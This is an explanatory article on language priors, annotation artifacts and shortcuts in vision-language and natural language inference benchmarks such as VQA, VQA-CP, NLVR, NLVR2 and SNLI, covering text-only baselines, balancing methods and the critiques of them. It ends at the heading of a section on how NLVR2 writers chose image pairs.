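# Language priors and annotation artifacts in vision-language benchmarks: how writing rules keep sentences from being answerable without the image

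## What it means to answer without looking at the image

A vision-language benchmark is a set of test items, each pairing text with one or more images, that researchers use to measure how well a computer system understands the two together. For example, one item in the benchmark NLVR2 (Natural Language Visual Reasoning for Real) has two photographs of acorns and a sentence stating that one of them shows "exactly two brown acorns in back-to-back caps" lying on green leaves. The system has to answer True or False, and the correct answer here is False.

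To work that out, a system would have to find the acorns, count them, see how the caps sit and check what lies behind them, in each photograph separately. *A Corpus for Reasoning About Natural Language Grounded in Photographs* (Suhr, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced NLVR2 to measure this ability. It requires joint reasoning, which uses both the text and the image, and compositional reasoning, which combines parts of a sentence, such as counts, relations and comparisons, to decide whether the sentence is true.

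But a system that answers False to everything also gets the item right. And if sentences containing "exactly" were false more often than true across the benchmark, a system could learn that pattern from the text and answer without using the photographs. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have found such patterns in many benchmarks and have changed how people write the sentences to remove them.

A language prior is a tendency, in the world or in a dataset, that makes one answer likely given the text alone. For example, snow is mostly white. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) found that "white" was the right answer to 95.65% of the validation questions containing the words "what", "color", "is" and "snow" in VQA v2, a large set of human-written questions about photographs. An annotation artifact is a regularity that comes from how the data was written or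 generated and that reveals the label. The people who wrote the original VQA questions could see the image, so they asked whether there was a clock tower in the picture only when there was one, as Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. A shortcut, the broadest of the three terms, is any cue that yields the right answer without the reasoning the benchmark is meant to test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions.

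Priors and artifacts overlap, since a set of questions about snow reflects both the colour of snow and the habits of the people who wrote them. Better writing instructions can remove an artifact, but countering the prior that snow is white requires finding a picture where it isn't.

### The hypothesis-only result

The term "annotation artifacts" comes from research on text without images. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). To build SNLI, a dataset for this task, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses, one for each label.

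In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task makes no sense without the premise, yet the classifier got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with premises from more varied genres, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label.

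The workers had fallen into habits when writing hypotheses. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by saying that she is *not* taking money for them, and a neutral hypothesis by adding that she sells them to help provide for her family. Across half a million examples, negation came to signal contradiction and purpose clauses neutral. Entailed hypotheses used vaguer words than their premises. The instructions probably encouraged this, since the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment for a premise about two dogs running through a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" both ended up among the five words most indicative of entailment. Length was also a cue, because half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral.

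Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets and beat the majority label on six. On SNLI, their hypothesis-only model scored 69.00%, against 34.28% for the majority label. The largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses on request. The problem also appeared in a dataset that researchers had generated from templates, where the hypothesis-only model reached 86.57% against a majority share of 65.44%. That beat the best published result for a model that saw both sentences.

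Gururangan and colleagues stress that the fault in SNLI lies in the distribution, so individual items can be correct and nobody will spot the problem by reading them one at a time. The success of their hypothesis-only classifier also doesn't show that the full models of the day ignored the premise. When they split the test set by whether that classifier had succeeded, the strongest of three full models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The gap suggests that the model relied heavily on the cues, though the second group may simply be harder for other reasons. But 72.7% is still far above anything the hypothesis alone would give on those items.

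### How well the text alone can do

How high could a system score if it saw only the text? Such a system cannot tell apart two items that share a text, so the best it can do is give each text its most common answer. Write P(q) for the share of items with text q, and P(a | q) for the share of those items whose answer is a. The best possible text-only accuracy is then

$$\sum_{q} P(q)\,\max_{a} P(a \mid q)$$

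Suppose a benchmark has two questions, each asked about 100 images, with the invented counts below.

| | Yes | No | Best text-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *As first written* | | | |
| Is there a clock? | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Is the man standing? | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Both questions | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| *After pairing each question equally with both answers* | | | |
| Is there a clock? | 50 | 50 | 50% |
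| Is the man standing? | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Both questions | 100 | 100 | 50% |

In both versions exactly half of all answers are "yes", so checking only the overall balance would show no difference. In the first version the text-only bound is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 90%. In the second it is 50%, however much computing power or knowledge a text-only system has. The real figures in VQA were not so far from these invented ones. Goyal and colleagues report that the answer was "yes" for 98% of questions starting "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those starting "Is the man standing". They concluded that evening out P(a) is not enough and that a dataset has to be balanced question by question.

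When every text occurs only once, the formula gives a useless bound of 100%, because each question has a single answer and the largest P(a | q) is always 1. Accuracy without the image then depends on whether features shared by different texts, like an opening phrase or a negation, predict the answer in both the training and test items. Repeating each text with every label avoids this complication, because the bound then holds on the test set itself.

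SNLI balanced labels across its premises but not its hypotheses. Each premise came with one hypothesis per label, so a premise by itself reveals almost nothing about the label. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2019) skips the premise-only test for that reason. In the hypotheses, Tan and colleagues found that the words "nobody is" pointed to contradiction by 222 to 1. In NLVR2, Suhr and colleagues balanced the sentences by matching each one with four pairs of photographs, two that make it true and two that make it false. The acorn sentence above, for example, is true of two other pairs. The image pairs are not balanced this way, so they could still contain a cue to the answer.

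### Three ways to skip the reasoning

An item may be answerable from the text alone, as with the colour of snow or the hypotheses in SNLI.

An example may also be answerable from the image alone. *Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2018) studied a task in which a system has to pick out the object in a photograph that a phrase describes. A good model trained with all the phrases removed still picked the right object 41.1% of the time, against 20.4% for random choice and 70.5% for the same model with the phrases. The paper's explanation is that the dataset's makers had only marked objects that shared the image with others of the same type, so a model could learn without the phrases that a lone backpack or bench was almost never the answer. *NLVR2 Visual Bias Analysis* (Suhr and Artzi, 2019) later found signs of a similar problem in NLVR2, with some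 image pairs having the same label more often than chance would explain.

Finally, an item may require both the question and the image, but only for a crude match between a word and an object. Dancette and colleagues searched for such matches in VQA v2. They ran an object detector over the images, listed each item's words, objects and answer, and used an algorithm to find combinations that often occurred together, keeping those that gave the right answer at least 30% of the time. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98.05% of the 667 training questions it applied to, but it fails on a question about the sport field in the background of a picture, where the answer is soccer.

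About 90% of the roughly 1.12 million rules combined question words with objects in the image. A classifier built from the rules scored 42.26% on the validation set, close to the 44.12% of a neural network given only the question and well above the 23.70% of one given only the image. Goyal and colleagues had already balanced this dataset, VQA v2, by giving questions a second image with a different answer, so pairing texts with several answers evidently does not stop this kind of matching. It only makes a system check the image for an object, such as a racket, as well as the words of the question. NLVR2 has a similar problem, the absent-object shortcut, in which a system calls a sentence false because an object named in it is missing from the images, without checking the rest of the sentence.

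Dancette and colleagues tested whether real models rely on such rules by collecting the 63,298 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown, a standard model of the time, scored 63.52% overall but 33.91% on these questions. Some of that drop is to be expected, since the selection favours unusual questions. Individual rules provide more direct evidence. One gives the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong on four, but UpDown and a second model, ViLBERT, gave the rule's answer on all 31.

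### The measuring tools

The simplest tool is the majority baseline, the score from giving the most common answer every time. It detects only an uneven mix of answers.

A text-only baseline is a model that researchers train or score on the text without the images, and an image-only baseline gets the images without the text. When either one beats the majority baseline, the dataset contains a cue on that side. On the public test set of NLVR2, the majority and text-only baselines both scored 51.1%, the image-only baseline scored 51.9%, and people scored 96.3%. The design of the dataset explains the text-only result, and Suhr and colleagues found that even BERT, a much stronger language model, gave no benefit when they built it into a model that saw both inputs. The image-only result is weaker evidence that the images contain no cue, because it shows only that one particular network found little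 to use.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a low score from a model given only part of the input can mislead. They added a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI so that the two words together determined the label. For example, A in the premise with B in the hypothesis meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. Each code word occurred equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone revealed the label, but a model that saw both could predict it without understanding either sentence. They found a similar problem in the unaltered SNLI, where a hypothesis-only model based on BERT scored 70.10%, and adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%. That noun is often something like "camera", which would not help a person decide whether a boy is crying.

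A high score without the image shows that a cue exists. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the warning that this does not show that models use the cue. Showing that requires items on which the cue gives the wrong answer, like the counterexamples of Dancette and colleagues.

A blind test runs a finished model that can accept images on a benchmark with the images removed. This has become the usual check for large multimodal models, and it detects the effect of what the model learned before seeing the benchmark, which a small text-only classifier would miss. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, give the example of a question about the height of a refrigerator, which a language model can answer from general knowledge of appliances. The test doesn't detect regularities that a model could learn from the benchmark but hasn't yet,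 so Brown and colleagues also train a text-only model on part of the test set and score it on the remainder. A blind score can also be too low because models sometimes refuse to answer when there is no image, and Brown and colleagues counted those refusals as wrong.

Consistency is the share of sentences for which a model is right on every image or image pair the sentence appears with, so it only makes sense for benchmarks that reuse their sentences. It grew out of work on NLVR2's predecessor, NLVR, which pairs each sentence with four computer-drawn images. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) trained a system to translate sentences into small programs. Because there were only two possible answers, a wrong program was right half the time by luck. So they gave credit only to programs that were right on all four images, which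 cut the chance of a lucky success from 1/2 to 1/16.

Consistency, the share of sentences a model judges correctly for every image pair, separates models that have similar accuracy. Always answering True gets 51.1% accuracy on the public NLVR2 test set but only 4.2% consistency, and it gets that 4.2% only because later checks removed some image pairs and left a few sentences with only true ones. The best of the original systems had 54.8% accuracy and 11.5% consistency. NLVR2 sentences come with 3.6 image pairs on average, and a guesser who was right 54.8% of the time, independently on each pair, would reach about the same consistency, so that system had hardly understood any sentence in full. Consistency still fails to penalise a crude cue that happens to give the right answer for every image pair that shares the sentence.

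## VQA: questions balanced with a second image after they were written

*VQA* (Visual Question Answering; Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) originally contained 614,163 questions about 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and 150,000 about 50,000 clip-art scenes. For each picture, three crowd workers each wrote a question while looking at it, and ten other people answered each question in a word or a short phrase. A system's answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people gave it, and partial marks if only one or two did.

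In trial runs, the researchers asked workers for questions that would stump a toddler, an alien or a smart robot. The robot prompt produced the most varied questions and, according to *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016), more difficult ones. In the final instructions, the researchers told workers that the robot could already recognise objects, scenes and colours, and asked them to "stump this smart robot". They also showed workers the questions others had written about the same picture and told them to ask only questions that require the image.

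A question can follow that rule and still hint at its answer simply because someone asked it. The clock-tower questions required the image, but people asked them only when the image showed a tower. Goyal and colleagues call this visual priming bias. They credit the observation to Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015), who found in *Yin and Yang* that this bias can also favour "no". Answering "no" to the 22 clip-art questions that begin "Are there leaves on" scores 98.18%, because people ask about leaves when a tree has none.

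These habits produced strong cues to the answers. In the photographic part of VQA, saying "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. "Tennis" is right for 41% of the questions that start with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that start with "How many". On the yes/no questions about clip-art, saying "yes" every time scores 68.67%, and a neural network given only the question scores 78.90%.

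Agrawal and colleagues asked people to answer the photograph questions without seeing the photographs. They scored 40.81%, against 83.30% with the photographs. A network trained only on questions and answers scored 50.39%, on a slightly different part of the test set. On yes/no questions, the people scored 67.60% without the photographs and the network scored 78.41%. Answering "yes" every time scored 70.81%, which was also higher than the people's score. People answering without the photographs can use only what they know about the world. The network had also been trained on many of the writers' questions and answers, so its lead probably comes mostly from the writers' habits.

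### Editing the picture until the answer flips

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the cues from the yes/no questions about clip-art. They chose clip-art because workers can edit it much more easily than a photograph. Each worker received a scene, a question and its answer, and had to change the scene so that the answer flipped. If the answer to "Is a cloud covering the sun?" was "yes", a worker could drag the sun into open sky.

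The instructions told workers to change as little as possible, first by altering an expression or a pose, then by moving objects, and only then by adding or removing them. The question also had to stay valid. For "Is the woman sitting on a couch?", a worker could not change the answer from "yes" to "no" by deleting the woman, and had to make her stand up or sit somewhere else.

Workers attempted 17,760 scenes and gave up on 2,137 because the clip-art library lacked something they needed, such as rain. On the balanced test set, a question-only network trained on balanced scenes scored 63.33%, slightly below the 63.85% for always answering "no". Both scores are well above 50%, mainly because the scoring rule gives either answer full marks when, for example, six of the ten people say "no" and four say "yes".

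Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted how often a model was right on both scenes of a pair. A question-only model gives both scenes the same answer, so it scores zero. Their own model, which focused on the objects mentioned in the question, got 34.73% of pairs right after training on balanced scenes and 9.84% after training on the original scenes. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the model trained on the original scenes did worse than chance, presumably because it tended to give both scenes the same answer.

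### Choosing a second photograph

Goyal and colleagues extended this balancing to photographs and to every kind of question. Workers could not edit a photograph, so they had to find another one.

For each photograph, Goyal and colleagues used the internal activations of an image-recognition network to find the 24 most similar photographs. A worker saw these 24, the question and the original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question "makes sense" but the answer is different. Ten new people then answered the question about the chosen photograph, and their most common reply became its answer. The researchers call the chosen photograph a complementary image. Together with the original, it forms a balanced pair, two similar images for which the same question has different correct answers.

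The balancing depends heavily on the "makes sense" rule, which requires a question's premise to hold in both images. The premise of "What is the woman doing?", for example, is that the photograph shows a woman. Goyal and colleagues explained the rule to the workers and gave them a qualification test on it. Without the rule, a worker could pair "Is the woman sitting?" with a photograph of an empty street. The answer would arguably be "no", but a system could get it by checking whether there is a woman anywhere, without looking at what she is doing. The rule still allows a photograph without a clock tower as the partner for "Is there a clock tower in the picture?", because that question asks whether the tower is present and doesn't assume it.

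The balanced dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs, nearly twice as many as the original. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of balancing with entropy, which is zero when one answer is always right and rises as the answers spread more evenly. Averaged across question types, the entropy of the answers rose by 56%.

They then trained several models on the original and the balanced data. The table gives the accuracy of three of these models. The strongest, MCB, had won the 2016 VQA challenge.

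| Training data | Original | Original | Balanced, cut to the original size | Balanced, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Original | Balanced | Balanced | Balanced |
| Always "yes" | 27.38 | 24.04 | 24.04 | 24.04 |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| MCB (question and image) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |

The question-only network's accuracy fell about seven points on the balanced test. Retraining it on the same amount of balanced data made almost no difference, and its accuracy rose to 43.01% with the larger training set. MCB did gain from balanced training. The image had come to matter more, since MCB's lead over the question-only network grew from about 12 points on the original data to about 16 on the full balanced data.

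MCB's fall from 60.36% to 54.22% is harder to interpret, because the balanced test is also visually harder. It contains pairs of photographs that an image-recognition network represents similarly. This visual difficulty cannot explain the question-only network's fall, since that network was not given the photographs.

Accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, where MCB dropped from 81.20% to 70.40% when only the test set was balanced. In the 2016 challenge, the top four systems were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, and Goyal and colleagues suspect that language priors made quite different models score about the same.

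### Why a question-only network still got 43%

Even with perfect pairing, a question-only system could have reached 50%, and the pairing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable second image for 22% of the questions, about 135,000. Some of these questions made no sense for any of the 24 photographs, often because the object mentioned was small in the original and missing from the others. Others made sense but the answer never changed, as with the colour of bananas. Goyal and colleagues thought that showing workers more photographs would help but cost more, though the collection may contain no photograph for which the answer to "Is the woman flying?" is "yes". For about 9% of the questions, the new photograph turned out to have the same answer as the original, because people disagreed about the answer or the worker had chosen badly.

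These figures give a rough ceiling on accuracy without images. Out of every 100 original questions, 22 keep one image and 78 get two, which makes 178 items. A system that always gave the best single answer to each question would be right on all 22 unpaired items, one item from each of the roughly 71 pairs whose answer changed, and both items from the 7 or so pairs whose answer stayed the same. That is 107 out of 178, or about 60%, before any partial credit. A real network scores lower because it has to predict the answers to new questions from similar ones.

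Balancing made answers less predictable, but the patterns that remain in the training questions also appear in the test questions, so a model that sees only the question can still guess fairly well. On the final VQA v2 test, a question-only network scored 67.01% on yes/no questions, against 61.20% for always answering "yes", and 31.55% on questions answered with a number.

### VQA-CP: making the priors disagree

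Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, left the questions and images as they were and changed which ones a model trains on. Their version, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), groups questions that share both their opening words and their answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white", but a dog question with the answer "black" goes into another group. Each group is then used either for training or for testing. The researchers also tried to make sure that the words and answers in the test appear somewhere in training, so that a model wouldn't have to name a colour that was absent from its training data.

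As a result, a common answer in training can be rare in the test. In the version made from the original VQA, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in training and "skiing" in the test. The next table compares models' accuracy on VQA v2 and on VQA-CP v2, the version made from it. SAN was a widely used model that uses the question to weight different parts of the image.

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
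|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question only | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 |

Models that could see the image lost more than 20 points. SAN's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 68.89% to 38.35%, which is below chance, so training must have biased it towards the wrong answer. Agrawal and colleagues also built GVQA, a model that separates recognising what is in the image from working out what kind of answer the question calls for. GVQA scored higher than SAN on VQA-CP v2, at 31.30%, but lower than SAN on VQA v2, at 48.24%.

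In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) point out that the answer frequencies in VQA-CP's test set are roughly the reverse of those in training. A model can exploit this without looking at the image by learning to answer "yes" to the kinds of questions whose usual training answer was "no". Most of the published methods they reviewed relied on knowing how the dataset had been split. Many researchers had also used the test set to choose their models' settings, because VQA-CP had no official validation set.

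Researchers often checked that their methods still worked under normal conditions, but they did so by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more even and the trick has little effect. Teney and colleagues built deliberately crude methods to show how little a good score could mean. One picks answers at random, using only the opening words of the question, and another blocks an ordinary model's top-scoring answer. Methods like these, including a random one, beat the best published results on some types of question.

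### Should a dataset have no cues at all?

VQA v2 weakened the language priors and VQA-CP reversed them. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) set the stricter standard that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the answer. They call a task that meets this standard a competency problem. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. In their view, a system that relies on the word has learned something about how reviewers write, not about how words combine into meaning.

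They also worked out how human habits break this condition. Suppose that questions with a certain feature, such as the words "Is there a clock", would have the answers "yes" and "no" equally often if nobody had any bias. Now suppose that writers discard a question with the answer "no" with probability r. For every "yes" question that remains, only 1 − r "no" questions do, so the share of "yes" answers is

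$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With no bias, the share of "yes" answers is 50%, and it approaches 100% as r approaches 1. To reach the 98% seen in VQA's clock questions, writers would have to drop about 98% of the questions whose answer would be "no".

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the share stays at 1/(2 − r) at any dataset size. A larger dataset also makes small biases easier to detect. By the usual rule of two standard errors, a word that appears 100 times must occur with one of two answers about 60% of the time for the link to be distinguishable from chance, but for a word that appears 10,000 times, 51% is enough.

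Gardner and colleagues then asked when editing existing items removes such cues. They concluded that edits should change the label about half the time, under strong assumptions that they say real edits won't fully meet. When every edit to a set of film reviews flipped the label, the edited reviews had about as many single-word cues as the originals. A complementary image avoids this problem on the text side, because the question stays the same and each of its words appears with both answers.

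They advise reducing priming, for instance by prompting writers with images instead of text. VQA's writers worked from images, but the images also primed them, by suggesting what to ask about. In compare-and-contrast writing, the method used for NLVR2, writers see several images and write a sentence that is true of some and false of others.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing cannot succeed, and VQA v2 is one of their examples. They argue that balancing single words is not enough. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" positive and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

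But balancing every combination of features leaves nothing to learn. For example, if the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, neither input alone predicts the output, so the data are balanced for single features. Balancing the pairs as well makes each pair appear equally often with 0 and 1, so the inputs no longer predict the output.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's third objection is that balancing can remove things a system ought to know. A person asked who the president of the United States is, with no further context, names the current one, although the right answer depends on the year and on whether the conversation is about a television series. They want models to keep such defaults, and to learn when context overrides them and when to ask or abstain. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not fall back on, and they accept that balancing removes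 some bad correlations.

For VQA the first objection is the strongest. VQA v2 still contained the combinations of question words and objects that Dancette and colleagues found, such as "sport" and a racket. The second does not apply to complementary images, because they make the question less informative on its own, but the question and image together still determine the answer. The third mainly concerns training data. A test of whether a system looks at the snow is no worse if "white" stops being a safe guess, but a system trained only on such data might lose a useful default. Agrawal and colleagues had similarly suggested that future models should rely on what is usual in the world, such as a blue sky, when they are unsure what an image shows.

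Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to Gardner and colleagues' claim that every single-word correlation is equally suspect. His example is the review "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will predict praise. But changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" does not. A dataset maker needs to remove only the correlation with "pizza", and word counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Using a small artificial grammar, Eisenstein also shows that changing certain words can change the label even when no single word predicts it. Perfect balance requires exact proportions of negated and plain sentences, which real text almost never has, so someone who understands the task has to decide which correlations are harmful.

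Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, draw a related distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good model should ignore it. "Not" is necessary, because nobody can judge a sentence correctly without noticing it, but it doesn't settle the answer by itself. In these terms, "clock" is necessary in "Is there a clock?", since a system that ignored the word could not identify what to look for. The system should not treat the word as sufficient, though, and a balanced pair tests for this because the word stays the same while the answer changes.

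Joshi and colleagues also warn that purpose-built test sets can exaggerate a weakness. They tested a language model on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where one does not follow from the other. It scored 56.2% on a purpose-built set and 93.6% on similar pairs from ordinary data. The purpose-built sentences contained constructions that were rare in its training data, so its mistakes may not all come from relying on shared words.

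Researchers have continued to balance data despite these arguments. In the original training examples used by *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), "nobody is" always signalled contradiction. Language models wrote new sentence pairs until it did so exactly half the time. But the aim has become more modest. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations across machine learning, notes that reducing a model's reliance on them usually lowers its average accuracy, and that some of these correlations provide useful context.

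### What became of VQA v2

The accuracies above come from networks from 2015 to 2018 and don't measure what current systems can do. In 2020 Teney and colleagues still called VQA v2 the most popular dataset for its task. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) place VQA and VQA-CP in an earlier generation of tests and say the field has moved on to broader, more expert-level tests as models saturated the older benchmarks.

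They also identify a risk that balancing was not meant to address. Benchmarks from VQA's generation separate training items from test items and check for shortcuts, but current models learn from much of the web before they are tested. The VQA v2 training and validation answers have been public for years, so a high score on the validation questions may now partly reflect memorized answers.

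## NLVR and NLVR2: sentences that must separate similar images, and a list of sentences not to write

Workers on VQA v2 looked for a second photograph after someone had already written the question, and often found none that worked. In compare-and-contrast writing, the images come first and the writer looks for a sentence that separates them, so every sentence starts out true of some images and false of others. Suhr, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *A Corpus of Natural Language for Visual Reasoning*, used this method to build NLVR (Natural Language for Visual Reasoning), a set of sentences about simple computer drawings. Suhr and other colleagues then adapted the method to photographs for NLVR2.

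### Drawings that contain the same objects

Each NLVR drawing has three grey boxes side by side, with one to eight objects in each. The objects are triangles, squares or circles, in black, blue or yellow and in three sizes. Half of the drawings show scattered objects, and the other half show only squares, stacked into towers of up to four. The researchers kept the range of shapes and colours small because they expected that with more variety, writers would just point out a colour or shape that some drawings had and others lacked. The small range led to sentences that combine several conditions.

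A worker saw four drawings, labelled A, B, C and D, and had to write one sentence that described A and B but not C or D. A program generated A and B independently, choosing their objects at random. It made C by shuffling the objects in A between the boxes, and made D from B in the same way.

In *Visual Reasoning with Natural Language*, Zhou, Suhr and Artzi (2017) give "there is a blue triangle" as an example of the trivial sentences they wanted to discourage. The worker needs a sentence that is true of A and false of C, but C has exactly the same objects as A, so if A contains a blue triangle, C does too. The same problem rules out any sentence that depends only on which objects the whole drawing contains, such as "there are exactly five yellow objects". A and C differ only in how the objects are arranged, so the sentence has to describe the arrangement, such as which objects share a box,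 which ones touch, or which one is on top of a tower.

*Natural Language for Visual Reasoning* (Suhr, Lewis and colleagues, 2017), a set of slides about the dataset, uses an example sentence that works well, "There is a box with 3 items of all 3 different colors". To check it, a system has to go through the boxes one at a time, count the items in each and compare their colours. Finding a black, a blue and a yellow object somewhere in the drawing isn't enough, because the shuffled drawing contains them too. The worker also has to find something that A and B share. The program generated those two drawings independently, so a description of an odd detail in A will rarely fit B.

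The shuffling also removes cues in the drawings. Suhr and Artzi point out that for every drawing that makes a sentence true, another with the same objects makes it false. A system therefore can't learn, for example, that sentences are usually true of drawings with many yellow squares.

The prompt had two more rules. Workers could not refer to the drawings by their labels, as in "In image A", because the researchers planned to show the sentence with one drawing at a time. They also could not mention the order of the boxes, as in "In the rightmost square", which let the researchers put the three boxes in any order without changing whether the sentence was true.

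### Checking the labels, and the text-only result

In a second phase, workers saw each sentence with one drawing at a time and labelled it true, false or nonsensical. The software shuffled the boxes, so a sentence that broke the rule about box order would show up as an error. The final label came from this phase and differed from the writer's intended label in 8.2% of cases.

The 3,974 writing tasks produced 15,896 sentence-drawing pairs. The researchers dropped 522 of them because the validators found them nonsensical or didn't agree clearly enough. They then put the boxes of the remaining 15,374 in all six orders, which gave 92,244 pairs with 3,962 different sentences. Five out of six pairs are therefore rearrangements of another pair, so the dataset is effectively smaller than 92,244.

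On the public test set, a network given only the sentences scored 57.18%, compared with 56.16% for answering "true" every time. A network given only the drawings scored 56.05%.

The design gives each sentence two true and two false drawings, so always answering "true" should score 50%. The extra six points come from the second phase, which means most of the changed labels went from false to true. Writers evidently wrote sentences that mistakenly fitted C or D more often than sentences that failed to fit A or B. A text-only system could benefit slightly, because "true" is a good guess for a sentence that fits three of the four drawings, and some wordings probably fit more drawings than others. This may explain the text-only network's one-point gain, but the gain is small, and the network's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across ten training runs.

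These baselines would be weak evidence without the design behind them. A simple network that received both the sentence and the drawing scored only 58.01%, so a network of this type might have missed a cue in the text even if there had been one. The best model that used the drawings, which assembled a network from smaller parts to match the structure of each sentence, scored 66.12%. Even a classifier that received an exact list of the objects and their positions instead of the drawing scored only 67.68%.

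### What photographs take away

NLVR's main limit is that its sentences are about a few coloured shapes. Zhou and colleagues announced that they were collecting a version with real photographs, which would cover many more kinds of objects and scenes.

A program generated every NLVR drawing, so researchers have a complete record of its objects and can change the drawing at will. Wu, Brantley and colleagues (2022) later used this in *lilGym*, writing a small program for each of 2,661 NLVR sentences that decides whether the sentence is true of any given arrangement of objects. NLVR2 gave up this control by using photographs from the web, which come with no such record and whose objects researchers can't rearrange.

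The "blue triangle" problem therefore comes back. If a chair appears in all the photographs that a sentence should be true of and in none of the others, the writer can separate them with "there is a chair". Suhr and colleagues could not rule out such sentences, so they tried to make them rare by collecting photographs that closely resembled each other and giving writers a list of sentences not to write.

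The researchers wanted sets of very similar images, in which the only difference might be, for example, the direction the same animal is facing. They could not use existing collections such as COCO, a large set of photographs of everyday scenes, because those collections don't contain such sets and most of their pictures are fairly simple and focus on one object.

### From a search query to eight photographs

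The researchers started from the 1,000 categories of an image-recognition contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Existing networks could already recognise these categories, so the difficulty would lie mostly in the reasoning. But some categories rarely appear in complex scenes. A seawall, for example, almost always appears alone, while an acorn often appears with other acorns. The researchers therefore ran trial searches for each category and looked at 25 sets of eight similar images. A category earned a point for every set in which at least half the images were interesting, and the researchers kept the 124 categories with the most points, split evenly between animals and objects.

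They called a photograph interesting if it met at least one of four conditions:

- it shows more than one instance of the category
- it shows an instance interacting with other objects
- it shows an instance doing something
- it shows a varied set of objects or features

They then wrote search queries to find such photographs. The queries combined the category's name with a number or group word ("group of cups"), a broader term ("flute woodwind"), a related object ("banana pear") or, for animals, an activity ("beagles eating"). For each useful result, they used Google's similar-images tool to find up to fifteen more photographs.

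Two groups of crowd workers cleaned up the search results. The first group removed images that did not load or did not show the category, along with artwork, collages and inappropriate content. The second removed duplicates and marked the photographs that were not interesting. For the search "two acorns", workers removed one picture without an acorn and marked three as uninteresting because each showed a single acorn. The researchers threw out any set with fewer than three interesting photographs. They sorted each remaining set with the interesting photographs first, then by similarity, and kept the top eight, so some sets of eight could have contained five uninteresting photographs.

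The next table gives the number of workers, the cost of each step and what remained after it.

| Step | Workers | Cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | – | 27,678 sets, 387,426 images |
| Removing unsuitable images | 53 | $1,311 | 19,500 sets, 250,862 images |
| Building sets of eight | 46 | $1,799 | 17,685 sets |
| Writing sentences | 99 | $9,570 | 31,418 sentences |
| Checking labels | 125 | $6,453 | 29,680 sentences, 107,292 examples |
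| Total | 167 | $19,133 | |

Some people worked on more than one step, which is why the total number of workers is smaller than the sum.

### Why the writers chose the pairs

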